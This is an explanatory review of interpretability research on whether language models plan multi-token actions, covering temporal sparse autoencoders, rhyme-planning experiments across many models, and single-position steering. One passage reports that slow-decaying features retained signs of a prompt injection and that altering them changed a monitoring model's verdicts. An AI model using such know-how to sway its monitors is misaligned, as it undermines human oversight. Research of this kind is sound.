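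When the team trained the model and metacontroller together instead, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. This suggests that the fixed model's activity was already organised around the subgoals, which helped the metacontroller find them.

The final experiment used reinforcement learning on a task that rewarded only completing the whole sequence. The pretrained model had about a one-in-a-million chance of success when choosing single moves at random. GRPO, a standard method for training language models, failed to learn the task within a million attempts. Reinforcement learning that chose controller codes instead of single moves reached a high success rate.

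These results weaken the objection that training on the next step puts no pressure on a model to represent anything longer, but they don't show that the model can keep an action going by itself. The controller, an outside network, acted on the residual stream at every step, both sustaining each action and ending it. In the apology example, this would be like a researcher steering the feature at every word. The tasks also consisted of reusable subgoals by design, which makes options easier to find than they might be in ordinary text. Kobayashi and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

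### What a single-position dictionary can show

Most sparse dictionaries describe one position at a time, so each of the three mechanisms would leave a different trace in them.

Repeated activation would be the easiest to notice, because the same feature would be active throughout the apology. However, its activity alone wouldn't show whether an apology was coming or already in the text.

Stored activation would be easy to miss. The feature might be active on only one full stop, after a complaint, and its label might be "full stops in customer emails". The information that attention carries to later positions could activate different features there, and nothing in the dictionary would link them to the original feature.

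If a model produced an apology as a token chain, the dictionary would correctly contain a clear feature for each step and none for the whole phrase. But a dictionary that had failed to learn the model's apology feature would look the same, so the absence of a feature for the whole behaviour from the dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, identify an assumption behind these limits. The usual training objective adds up a separate penalty for each position. In probabilistic terms, it treats the features at different positions as independent:

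P(z_1, …, z_T) = P(z_1) × P(z_2) × … × P(z_T)

Real activations at different positions are far from independent. In the models Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation. Their alternative splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier positions and a part that is new. The predictable part should contain any action in progress, but also other things that last, such as the topic of the conversation.

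### Dictionaries for longer stretches of text

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps one set of features per position but adds a term to the training objective. For a fifth of the features, this term favours similar activity on neighbouring tokens and different activity on tokens from other texts. These features follow the subject of a passage more steadily. When the team joined unrelated texts, different features became active in each part, though a few stayed active after their own text had ended.

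They also tried steering with 30 features. Strong steering with ordinary autoencoder features often made the model repeat particular tokens, while the steadier features changed the subject of the text and left it more coherent. One would expect such a difference if the ordinary features promoted a word and the steadier ones promoted a longer behaviour. But steering at every position, the usual method, can't show how long a feature's own effect lasts. And because the training rewards steady activity, it could miss a feature that is active once and read back later.

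Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, doubt that abstract features are steady in the first place. They report that such features often activate at scattered positions. Their autoencoder takes the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation:

h̄ = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n

Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* presents averaging over several tokens as a practical aid for reading transcripts. A transcript can otherwise produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In one example, an assistant wrongly answers that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The single-position features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged ones included a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

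Der and colleagues compared single-position features with averaged features on 2,000 turns. A language model was given a list of the features active in a turn and had to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 95.0 percent of the time with the most active single-position features and 73.9 percent with averaged ones. But it judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of the turn in 79.7 percent of comparisons.

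The average h̄ is good for describing a reply but bad for finding what caused it. It doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so it can't show whether a feature was active before the apology or during it. Averaging also dilutes brief activity. A feature with a strength of 10 at one position in a 200-token turn adds only 0.05 to the average, so stored activation would almost vanish.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, train dictionaries on averages over shorter stretches of 32 to 512 tokens. In random samples of 1,000 features from each dictionary, 34.8 percent of the averaged features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2 percent of the features from a single-position dictionary. The averaged features were also better at detecting backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. After the team removed giveaway words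 such as "wait", the averaged features still detected 66 percent of cases, while the single-position features detected under 5 percent. A model backtracks over several tokens, so this comes close to detecting an action, but only once the backtracking appears in the text.

Another of their designs uses one stretch of text to predict the average activation of its neighbour. The model processes the two stretches separately, with no attention between them, so nothing it stores in the first can affect the second. The features therefore can't capture causes, only what the two stretches have in common, such as their subject.

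A different approach is to give each feature a memory. In Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a feature's state s at step t combines its previous state with its new activity a:

s_t = λ × s_{t−1} + (1 − λ) × a_t

Training sets λ separately for each feature. With λ = 0.5, almost nothing of an activation is left after ten tokens. With λ = 0.99, about 90 percent is left after ten tokens and 37 percent after a hundred. Most features decayed quickly, and a few decayed slowly. In one test, the slow features retained signs of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in text that a model reads) over long contexts. Changing these features also changed the verdicts of a model monitoring for such attacks.

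Luo and colleagues found that after a feature activates, the residual stream at later positions stays partly aligned with the feature's direction, which is a reason to expect slow features even in ordinary autoencoders. The alignment lasts longer in real documents than in text made by shuffling together sentences from different documents. The language model could be activating the feature again or storing the earlier activation, and only an intervention on the model could distinguish between these explanations.

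The formula for s_t is the same as the metacontroller's update for z_t, with 1 − λ in place of β_t. Unlike β_t, which can change from one step to the next, λ is fixed after training, so a slow feature can only fade at a constant rate once its input stops. It can represent that an apology began some time ago, but it can't drop to zero at the word that completes the apology.

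## Whether models represent a word before they reach it

It is hard to test whether a model represented an apology in advance, because an apology has no fixed wording. It is easier to test this for a single word, since a researcher can look for a feature for the word before the model writes it, suppress the feature, and see whether the word still appears. Much of this research uses rhyming couplets, because the end of the first line restricts how the second line can end but not which words come before the rhyme.

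### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning, which is planning that doesn't appear in the model's written output. Suppose a model has read n tokens and contains a representation of some later word t. The model is planning only if both of these hold:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
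- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce words before t that lead up to it.

Their example of the difference is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. For backward planning, the Austin representation would also have to cause the model to write "is". This is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without knowing any capitals.

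### Why decoding later text is not enough

Earlier studies mostly looked for information about later text in a model's activity without changing that activity. Hanna and Ameisen describe three of them. In 2023 Pal and colleagues decoded later tokens from a model's activity at one position, but did not call this planning. In 2025 Dong and colleagues probed the activity at the end of a prompt for properties of the coming reply, and Pochinkov tried to decode the topic of a paragraph from the activity just before it. Both 2025 studies treated successful decoding as evidence of planning.

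Hanna and Ameisen disagree that a model must be planning if a probe can predict its later output. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan because each number follows from the last. Probes can also decode information that the model never uses.

They tested the second point with a design like that of Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a simple children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer of Llama 3 8B, but below 0.5 for most of the Qwen-3 models.

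Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activity in every layer at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had been relying on a choice stored there, it should now have written the other animal. It did so less than 10 percent of the time in every model tested, and the original animal usually appeared instead. The model may have stored the same information at other tokens as well, in which case replacing the activity at one token would not be enough to change the animal. But the sentences also showed little sign of preparing for a particular animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", using adjectives that would suit many animals.

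### Preparing for later tokens

Wu and colleagues proposed two ways training might lead a model to compute something about a later word. The model may compute something because it will help with later predictions (pre-caching), or what it computes for the present prediction may also help with later ones (breadcrumbs). Using probes, they found pre-caching in a task of adding up sine values. After the first layer, the probes could recover each position's own sine value, which didn't help the prediction at that position. After the second layer, they could recover the values from earlier positions, which the model had combined into a sum.

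Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, the model may compute it at others where it isn't. They call this circuit sharing. For a feature at a given layer and position, they split the training gradient into three parts:

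∇L = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from predicting the next token, the pre-cached part from later predictions that use the feature through attention, and the shared part from computation that doesn't pass through that layer and position.

Rofin and colleagues applied this to a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. At any moment, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so representing them doesn't help the next prediction. The model represented them anyway, though less well than other squares. For these squares, the estimated contribution of the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 2.7. The intervals for the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared part (2.9 to 9.9) were both above zero, and the shared part seems to have contributed more.

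A feature for a later word could therefore be active early as a side effect of how the model computes that word elsewhere. How much a model represents about later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' internal activity into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes carried about later tokens. On text from an artificial grammar, the codes were informative mainly about the next few tokens, while on a path-finding task they were also informative about later steps.

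Backward planning doesn't always require pre-caching. A feature for "accountant" that leads the model to write "an" improves the next prediction, so the direct part of the gradient reinforces it. But if the model chooses a word at the start of a line and the choice has no effect until the end, only later predictions benefit, so pre-caching is required.

### The "grab it" and "rabbit" couplet

The best-known evidence for planning comes from a poem by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

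They expected to find improvisation, in which the model writes most of the line freely and finds a word with the right sound and meaning only at the end. Instead, when they traced what had caused "rabbit", much of it came from the newline token between the two lines. The process they describe has four steps:

1. Features active at "it" in the first line activate features for rhymes with endings such as "it" and "et".
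2. The rhyme features activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These are active at the newline, before the second line begins.
3. Partway through the line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". This helps to produce the word "like".
4. Just before the end of the line, the "rabbit" features promote "say rabbit" features, which raise the score of the word itself.

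Step 3 is backward planning and step 4 is forward planning. To test them, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline. The line then tended to end in "habit", and the words before it changed too, calling the hunger "a powerful habit" instead of comparing it to something.

In another experiment, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They made this change at one token position at a time and measured how likely the model was to end the line differently. Only the change at the newline had any effect, and the planned-word features were active only there. This looks like the stored activation described in the previous section.

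They then injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases, often without rhyming. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the model had written about a meadow to arrive at the word. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

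These results satisfy the four tests for an action feature. The word "rabbit" isn't in the prompt, its features are active before the line begins, and changing them at one position affects several later words. The behaviour, writing a line that ends with a particular word, is modest but spans several tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined, either because their dictionary lacked the relevant features or because the model didn't always plan. They describe their case studies as a biased sample, since their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the same system because Anthropic has not released the model or the dictionary.

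### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. The prompt describes a profession or object and stops just before the article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a".

Of the task's 458 descriptions, 353 required "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 percent of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correctly wrote "an" in some of the cases that required it, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80 percent of them.

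Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word that were active at "is". In the largest model, features for accountants and accounting activated features for saying "an". They then changed the planned-word features in two ways:

- Where a model had succeeded, they set these features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only for words that needed "an".
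- Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features' activity by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where it was correct, while the cases that needed "a" hardly changed.

Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve performance. The difference between the articles makes sense because "a" is the default, and a model needs to represent the coming word mainly when it has to depart from that default. The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have some of the same mechanism. These models had far fewer active planned-word features when they failed than when they succeeded.

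One objection is that the "accountant" feature may raise the score of "an" directly, because it points in a similar direction to the output vector for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planned-word features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the planned-word features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those for saying "an".

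Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. Writing "an" would then require no planning, just like writing the first piece of "nappies". This is plausible because models may treat some common phrases as single units. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which some animals leave a group and the model has to complete a sentence that begins "Now, there". If one dog remains, the model has to write "is" before "1". A phrase such as "is 1 dog" is much less likely to be stored as a unit, yet they found the same pattern of planned-word features, and changing those features had similar effects.

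The number task also shows that a model can produce the right word without planning for it. Smaller models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the correct number, while the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to agree with the verb.

The results were mixed in other languages. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, and the noun determines which one. In a set of ten sentences, swapping the features that represent the planned noun produced the expected measure word in about 20 percent of cases in the smallest model and 52 percent in the largest. In Spanish, where the model had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, Hanna and Ameisen found few planned-word features, and changing them had little effect.

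Whether any of this counts as "planning" is debatable. The model works out "accountant" and uses it to find "an", just as it worked out "Texas" and used it to find "Austin" in the Dallas example. The main difference is that it goes on to write "accountant" but doesn't write "Texas". The accountant example meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning because the same representation affects both the article and the noun. Its similarity to the Dallas example suggests that short-range planning may need only ordinary multi-step computation.

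### Weak backward planning in couplets

A couplet is a harder test because the plan has to last for a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen-3 models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent counting rhymes that match only in the vowel.

In the larger models, most of the second line seemed to involve little planning. Near its end, features representing a nearby line ending became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features representing its sound were active, bringing information about the rhyme to the current position. Other features then ended the line.

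The features for line endings behave somewhat like the termination condition of an option in reinforcement learning. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified these features, the second line ended early, and when they pushed the features below zero, the line ran much longer than usual. Amplifying the features for being near the end of the line made the larger models rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Hanna and Ameisen made these changes at every new token, so the results don't show that one brief activation has a lasting effect.

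To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme at the end of that line and added features for a different rhyme. The two largest models then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This is a sizeable effect, given that the models didn't always rhyme even without this change.

For backward planning, the words in the middle of the line should also make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the one written under steering, and asked the model to finish each while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the rhyme, then one would expect

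P(new rhyme | steered line) > P(new rhyme | original line)

Steering changed the middle of the line, and in the larger models the change was greater than random sampling would produce. But the new rhyme was about as likely after the new words as after the original ones.

Some couplets showed signs of planning over a shorter distance. In one that ended "in the night", a "say night" feature was active before the model finished the phrase. Hanna and Ameisen used features like this to steer models as they continued unrelated stories. Sometimes the model wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10 percent of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text to fit it.

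### Improvisation in Gemma 2 2B

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, and the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but none of the features in the traced computation met the study's conditions for planning. Features for word sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", seemed to combine late in the line. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

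In this study, a model counts as planning only if changing a feature early on removes the planned word and also alters the next token and at least one other word before the planned one. A model that stored a rhyme and used it only at the end of the line would not count, though it would meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning. The study reports a detailed analysis of only this one couplet.

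The same model did plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After writing the name of the list, it could either close the bracket or add a comma and specify how to sort. A feature promoting "1" was already active at that point, eight tokens before the model would write the number if it chose the comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket, and the program failed its test. In other coding tasks, and sometimes at neighbouring tokens in the same task, the model improvised. The base version of the model did worse on tasks that involved planning but still solved those that needed only improvisation.

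### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, came to a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They did not use sparse dictionaries. For two groups of first lines with different rhymes, they calculated the steering vector

s = 1.5 × (average activity for rhyme 2 − average activity for rhyme 1)

and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in all the models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model's normal rhymes did.

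This result alone cannot distinguish planning from improvisation. A model could ignore the rhyme until the last word of the second line, then use the end of the first line to determine which sound it needs. A vector that makes "sick" look like "pain" would still change the rhyme, because the model would get the wrong sound from the first line. The intervention may change how the model represents the text it has already processed, as steering the feature for "primary" seemed to do, rather than what it plans to write.

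Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word with nothing in the prompt to indicate that it should rhyme. For example, one line in their data was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If a model that is given only "And stood for years, enduring every" tends to add a word that rhymes with "trick", then the earlier words in the line already make that rhyme more likely. All 23 models produced the rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, they produced the new rhyme at similar rates.

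This is evidence of backward planning even in small models, though there may be another explanation. Because the models also determine where a line ends, a model that improvised could score above chance if it tended to end lines wherever a rhyming word happened to fit.

The conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's results may come partly from how each team measured backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model chose the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only the words of the second line could influence that choice. Hanna and Ameisen also changed only the rhyme features their search found, and they estimate that it missed a fair number.

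Adding the vector at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, one first line ended in "a bird's wing" and the model's second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering at the newline towards words like "light" produced "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions differ from the third word on, so the planned rhyme affected at least four words before the last one.

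Two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in the four couplets that Maar and colleagues examined. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they contributed substantially only at certain points, usually late in the second line.

The team also asked the models questions whose answers began with a vowel or a consonant. Steering at the question mark changed the answer, and in all 23 models it also changed how often "a" or "an" came before it. This agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's results for short-range planning, although they found much less of it in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The heads that carried the rhyme contributed little here, so rhyming and answering questions seem to use different mechanisms.

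### Information that models do not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes could decode from models with what the models used. They tested 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. Probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyming word came on average about eight tokens after the newline. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline also clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line. By the standard of the earlier decoding studies, these three models would seem to plan the rhyme at the newline.

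Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at one token with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the model's line used the new rhyme. The figures below are for replacing the activity at all layers at once.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
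| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the newline. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on activity at the last word. Around layer 30, that influence moved to the newline, mostly through five attention heads. Patching only the route through these heads produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for replacing the newline's activity at the most effective layer.

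The other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, kept using the last word of the first line. Their newline contained information about the rhyme, but changing it had almost no effect. The experiment used five pairs of prompts per model, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the rest is large. The experiment tested only the rhyme at the end, not whether the earlier words led up to it.

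### A stress test on small models

The most detailed attempt to reproduce the newline result is Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which covers four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open transcoders. Jacopin had earlier reported a successful replication in two of these models in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), but later added a correction explaining that steering had worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, not at the newline.

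In the new study, Jacopin again found that steering worked at only one position, close to where the rhyming word appears. Randomly chosen features also had their largest, though much smaller, effects there. An effect confined to one position is therefore not by itself evidence of planning. The location of that position also matters, and in Claude it was the newline, several words before the rhyme.

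Jacopin then ended the prompt at the newline so that the model had to write a whole line, as Claude had. Steering at the newline had a strong but very brief effect. With one Gemma transcoder, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line still ended with the rhyme that the prompt called for. In a typical sample, injecting "around" produced "Around the beach he soon found out."

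This may reflect the choice of features more than how the model works. Jacopin chose features whose output vectors directly promoted a word, so one would expect them to make the model write that word immediately. Lindsey and colleagues had found theirs by tracing back from a completed line, but there were no open tools for doing this with Jacopin's transcoders.

The last experiment avoided the problem by using no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems whose text before the newline differed only in the last word, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the activity at the newline in one poem with the activity from the other, in every layer. The next line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test was sensitive enough to detect a rate of 1.4 percent. The experiment covered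 only Gemma 2 2B, because the Llama model didn't rhyme reliably enough on these prompts.

These results suggest that the small models choose the rhyme only when they reach it. Jacopin considers this the simplest explanation but not an established finding, because it rests on a failure to find a plan.

| Study | Models | Change made | Effect on the rhyme | Effect on earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
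| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned-word features at the newline | Injected word ended the line in 70% of cases | Led up to the new word |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* | Gemma 2 2B | Features for the final word | Only at the last step | None found |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme features at the end of line one | New rhyme in about 40% of lines in the largest models | Changed, but did not favour the new rhyme |
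| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering vector at the last word or newline | Last word: all models. Newline: pronounced in two sizes of Gemma | Favoured the new rhyme |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | All activity at the last word or newline | Newline: only Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Features or all activity at the newline | No detectable change | Mainly the first word of the line |

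### Model size or the limits of the tools

Model size explains some of these differences. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were better at choosing "an" and at adapting a line to a word. In the Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model used the newline, but the 12-billion-parameter model did not. Jacopin studied much smaller models, and estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger.

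But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B responded to steering at the newline, while Llama 3.1 70B responded to neither steering nor replacement there. How each family was built or trained must also matter. Training on a model's own output may be one factor. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives "an" from the training text and can continue as if it had been right. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes, could put more pressure on it to plan. Maar and colleagues did find stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in base ones.

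Studies that rely on dictionary features have a serious problem, because their results can depend heavily on the tools. In Jacopin's experiments, the largest effects of the same procedure ranged from about a fourfold to a ten-millionfold increase in a word's probability, and they varied more with the transcoder than with the model. With one transcoder, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold. A failure to steer with a few features is therefore weak evidence that a model has no plan. Steering vectors have a similar weakness. Their natural length varies about tenfold between models, so the same multiplier can be a weak intervention in one model and a very strong one in another.

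Replacing the whole activation at the newline requires no feature dictionary, so missing features can't explain why it had no effect. The models in which it failed probably don't store the rhyme at the newline. They could still store a plan elsewhere, or store copies at several tokens so that changing one is not enough. In most open models, the last word of the first line strongly influences the rhyme, but this is hard to interpret because the word is already in the text and a model that improvises would also need it.

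In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words that were not in the prompt, such as "rabbit". Most of the experiments on open models changed only the rhyme sound, which the model could take from the first line. A representation of "words that sound like light" records a constraint on the next line but not which word will satisfy it. Because an action feature must do more than respond to existing text, the "rabbit" features are better evidence than a rhyme feature, even if steering works equally well with both.

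The evidence for planning one word ahead is fairly good, and several open models show it. Planning across a whole line is well supported in one model from 2024 and in a few cases elsewhere, but not every model does it when writing a rhyme. None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026, though the trend with size gives some reason to expect more planning in those models.

### Ordinary features for the planned word

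The features involved in planning don't seem to be specific to planning. Lindsey and colleagues found the "green" feature because it acted as a planned word in one poem, but it is also active when the word "green" appears in all kinds of text, even misspelled. Hanna and Ameisen report the same about Qwen-3, whose accounting features represent accounting wherever it comes up, not only when the model is about to write "accountant". In the Spanish task, the few planned-word features they found responded to the English word.

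This supports the weak claim that some features sometimes work as actions, because the "rabbit" feature at the newline affects the whole next line before the word has appeared. The same evidence counts against the strong claim that action features are a separate kind, because the feature also represents a rabbit when the model reads about one. Whether it acts as a plan seems to depend on where it is active and how later layers and attention heads use it. The features for 4 + 5 were similarly flexible.

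The evidence against separate features is stronger for Claude than for Qwen-3. In their automatic search, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as relevant to planning only if it promoted the planned word directly or was often most active on text containing it. The search would have missed a feature that was active only before the word and acted only through later layers. Lindsey and colleagues applied no such filter. They traced the causes of a word and examined whatever they found, though their dictionary may also have lacked some features. Some features in these experiments do relate more to output, such as the "say rabbit" features, which promote a word, and the end-of-line features, which control when the model stops.

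Ma and Rui found information about the rhyme in places where it had no effect, which makes a plan harder for a monitor to recognise. Even if "rabbit" is active at the newline of a poem that has not mentioned rabbits, the monitor would need evidence that the model uses the feature at that position. The hypothetical apology feature poses a similar problem because it is also active on other people's apologies.

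Researchers can also trace back from a planned word, as Lindsey and colleagues did from "rabbit", but no single token represents a refusal or an apology. For these, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in activation space that corresponds to the whole behaviour. Researchers would first have to find that direction.

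## Directions that shape a whole response

To find a direction for a whole behaviour, researchers usually compare averages. They record a model's residual stream on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activity with the behaviour − average activity without it

They then steer with v to see whether the behaviour appears. This method has produced directions for character traits, emotions, refusals and reasoning steps, and a related method gives directions for tasks such as translation. Steering with some of these directions changes a reply from beginning to end, so they look like good candidates for high-level action features.

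But some of these directions represent standing dispositions rather than actions. A standing disposition, such as sarcasm, is a lasting tendency that affects how a model does whatever it is doing. A translation ends with the last word of the source text, and a refusal ends once the model has declined, but sarcasm has no such end point. A model can translate, apologise or refuse sarcastically, so detecting sarcasm in its activity before a reply would show the reply's tone, but not which of these actions the model was about to take.

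### Steering at every position

The usual evidence for these directions has a weakness. Many common methods add the vector repeatedly while the model writes, as Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough*. A direction that only makes the next word more likely to be French could therefore produce a 200-word French reply if a researcher added it at 200 positions. Repeated additions can also amplify one another across layers and tokens, according to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*.

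A better experiment steers only at p, the last position before the reply. If the whole reply still changes, something must have carried the effect forward from p. Attention heads at later positions may have read the altered activity at p, which would be a case of stored activation. Or the steering may have changed only the first words, and the model then continued from those words. Even an unsteered model would probably continue in French after "Bien sûr".

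To separate the two, a researcher can control the opening of the reply. If B means that the rest of the reply shows the behaviour, then

stored effect = P(B | same opening, steered at p) − P(B | same opening, not steered)

text effect = P(B | steered opening, not steered) − P(B | ordinary opening, not steered)

In an invented example, steering at p makes a shop's model open with "We are very sorry" instead of "Thank you for writing". After the apologetic opening, the model completes an apology 97 percent of the time with steering and 95 percent without it. After the ordinary opening, the unsteered model apologises 8 percent of the time. The stored effect is 2 points and the text effect is 87, so steering seems to have changed the opening and little else, although the 95 percent baseline leaves almost no room for an increase. The researcher should also measure the stored effect after the ordinary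 opening, where a lasting action would raise the apology rate above 8 percent.

### What a brief push can do

Zhu and Zhu steered four models on five tasks, intervening only over a short span that began at the last token of the prompt. Steering even one token often kept much of the control that steering every token gives, and it did less damage to the model's general abilities. In some tasks the model had to reason first and then give its final answer in a particular format, and the early steering still influenced that format.

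The idea came from a comparison with prompting. An instruction stands in the prompt only once, and later positions read it through attention. Zhu and Zhu prove that altering one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. Say that the head gives the last prompt token an unnormalised weight a_n and reads the value vector v_n from it, and that it would give an added token the weight a_p and read v_p. The altered token can replace both if it has

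a′ = a_n + a_p

v′ = (a_n v_n + a_p v_p) / (a_n + a_p)

The head then receives the same weighted sum and divides it by the same total. One steering vector can do this if some direction changes how much attention the token attracts without changing its value vector. The match is exact for one head in one layer, with the rest of the context held fixed. The error can grow in proportion to the distance between the query at the reading position and the queries that match. So an altered position can in principle work like an instruction, though the proof doesn't show that the steering vectors researchers use work this way.

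Zhu and Zhu expect the effects of a brief push to last both through the activity it alters and through the text it helps produce. Their experiments don't separate these two routes. In the formatting tasks, a model might mention the required format early in its reasoning and later follow what it wrote.

A small change to the opening of an answer can improve the whole solution without a lasting internal state. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where attention can no longer carry it to later tokens. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one. Its effect was concentrated on the first token of the answer, where it mainly promoted "To". In another model, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap and mainly promoted "Step" as the first token. Supplying the opening as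 text worked even better than the vector in that model when it always took its most probable next token.

Brief steering can also fail. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) tried to change the tense and aspect of verbs, for example in "It is snowing". Steering while the model wrote was consistently more effective than steering the prompt, which worked only when the task was to repeat a sentence. Steering once, at the end of a verb phrase, did not override what the earlier words had established. This was a small case study with three examples per task.

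Steering at a single position also often requires high strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) measured how strongly a model could be steered before its output became corrupted. For a Gemma model, the limit was 50 when steering only the last prompt token but 5 when steering every prompt token. Success at one position is therefore more convincing if the researcher also checks that the model's activity stays within its natural range.

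### Task directions

The best-known directions for tasks come from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", a model can answer "dirty" for "clean" without being told to give opposites.

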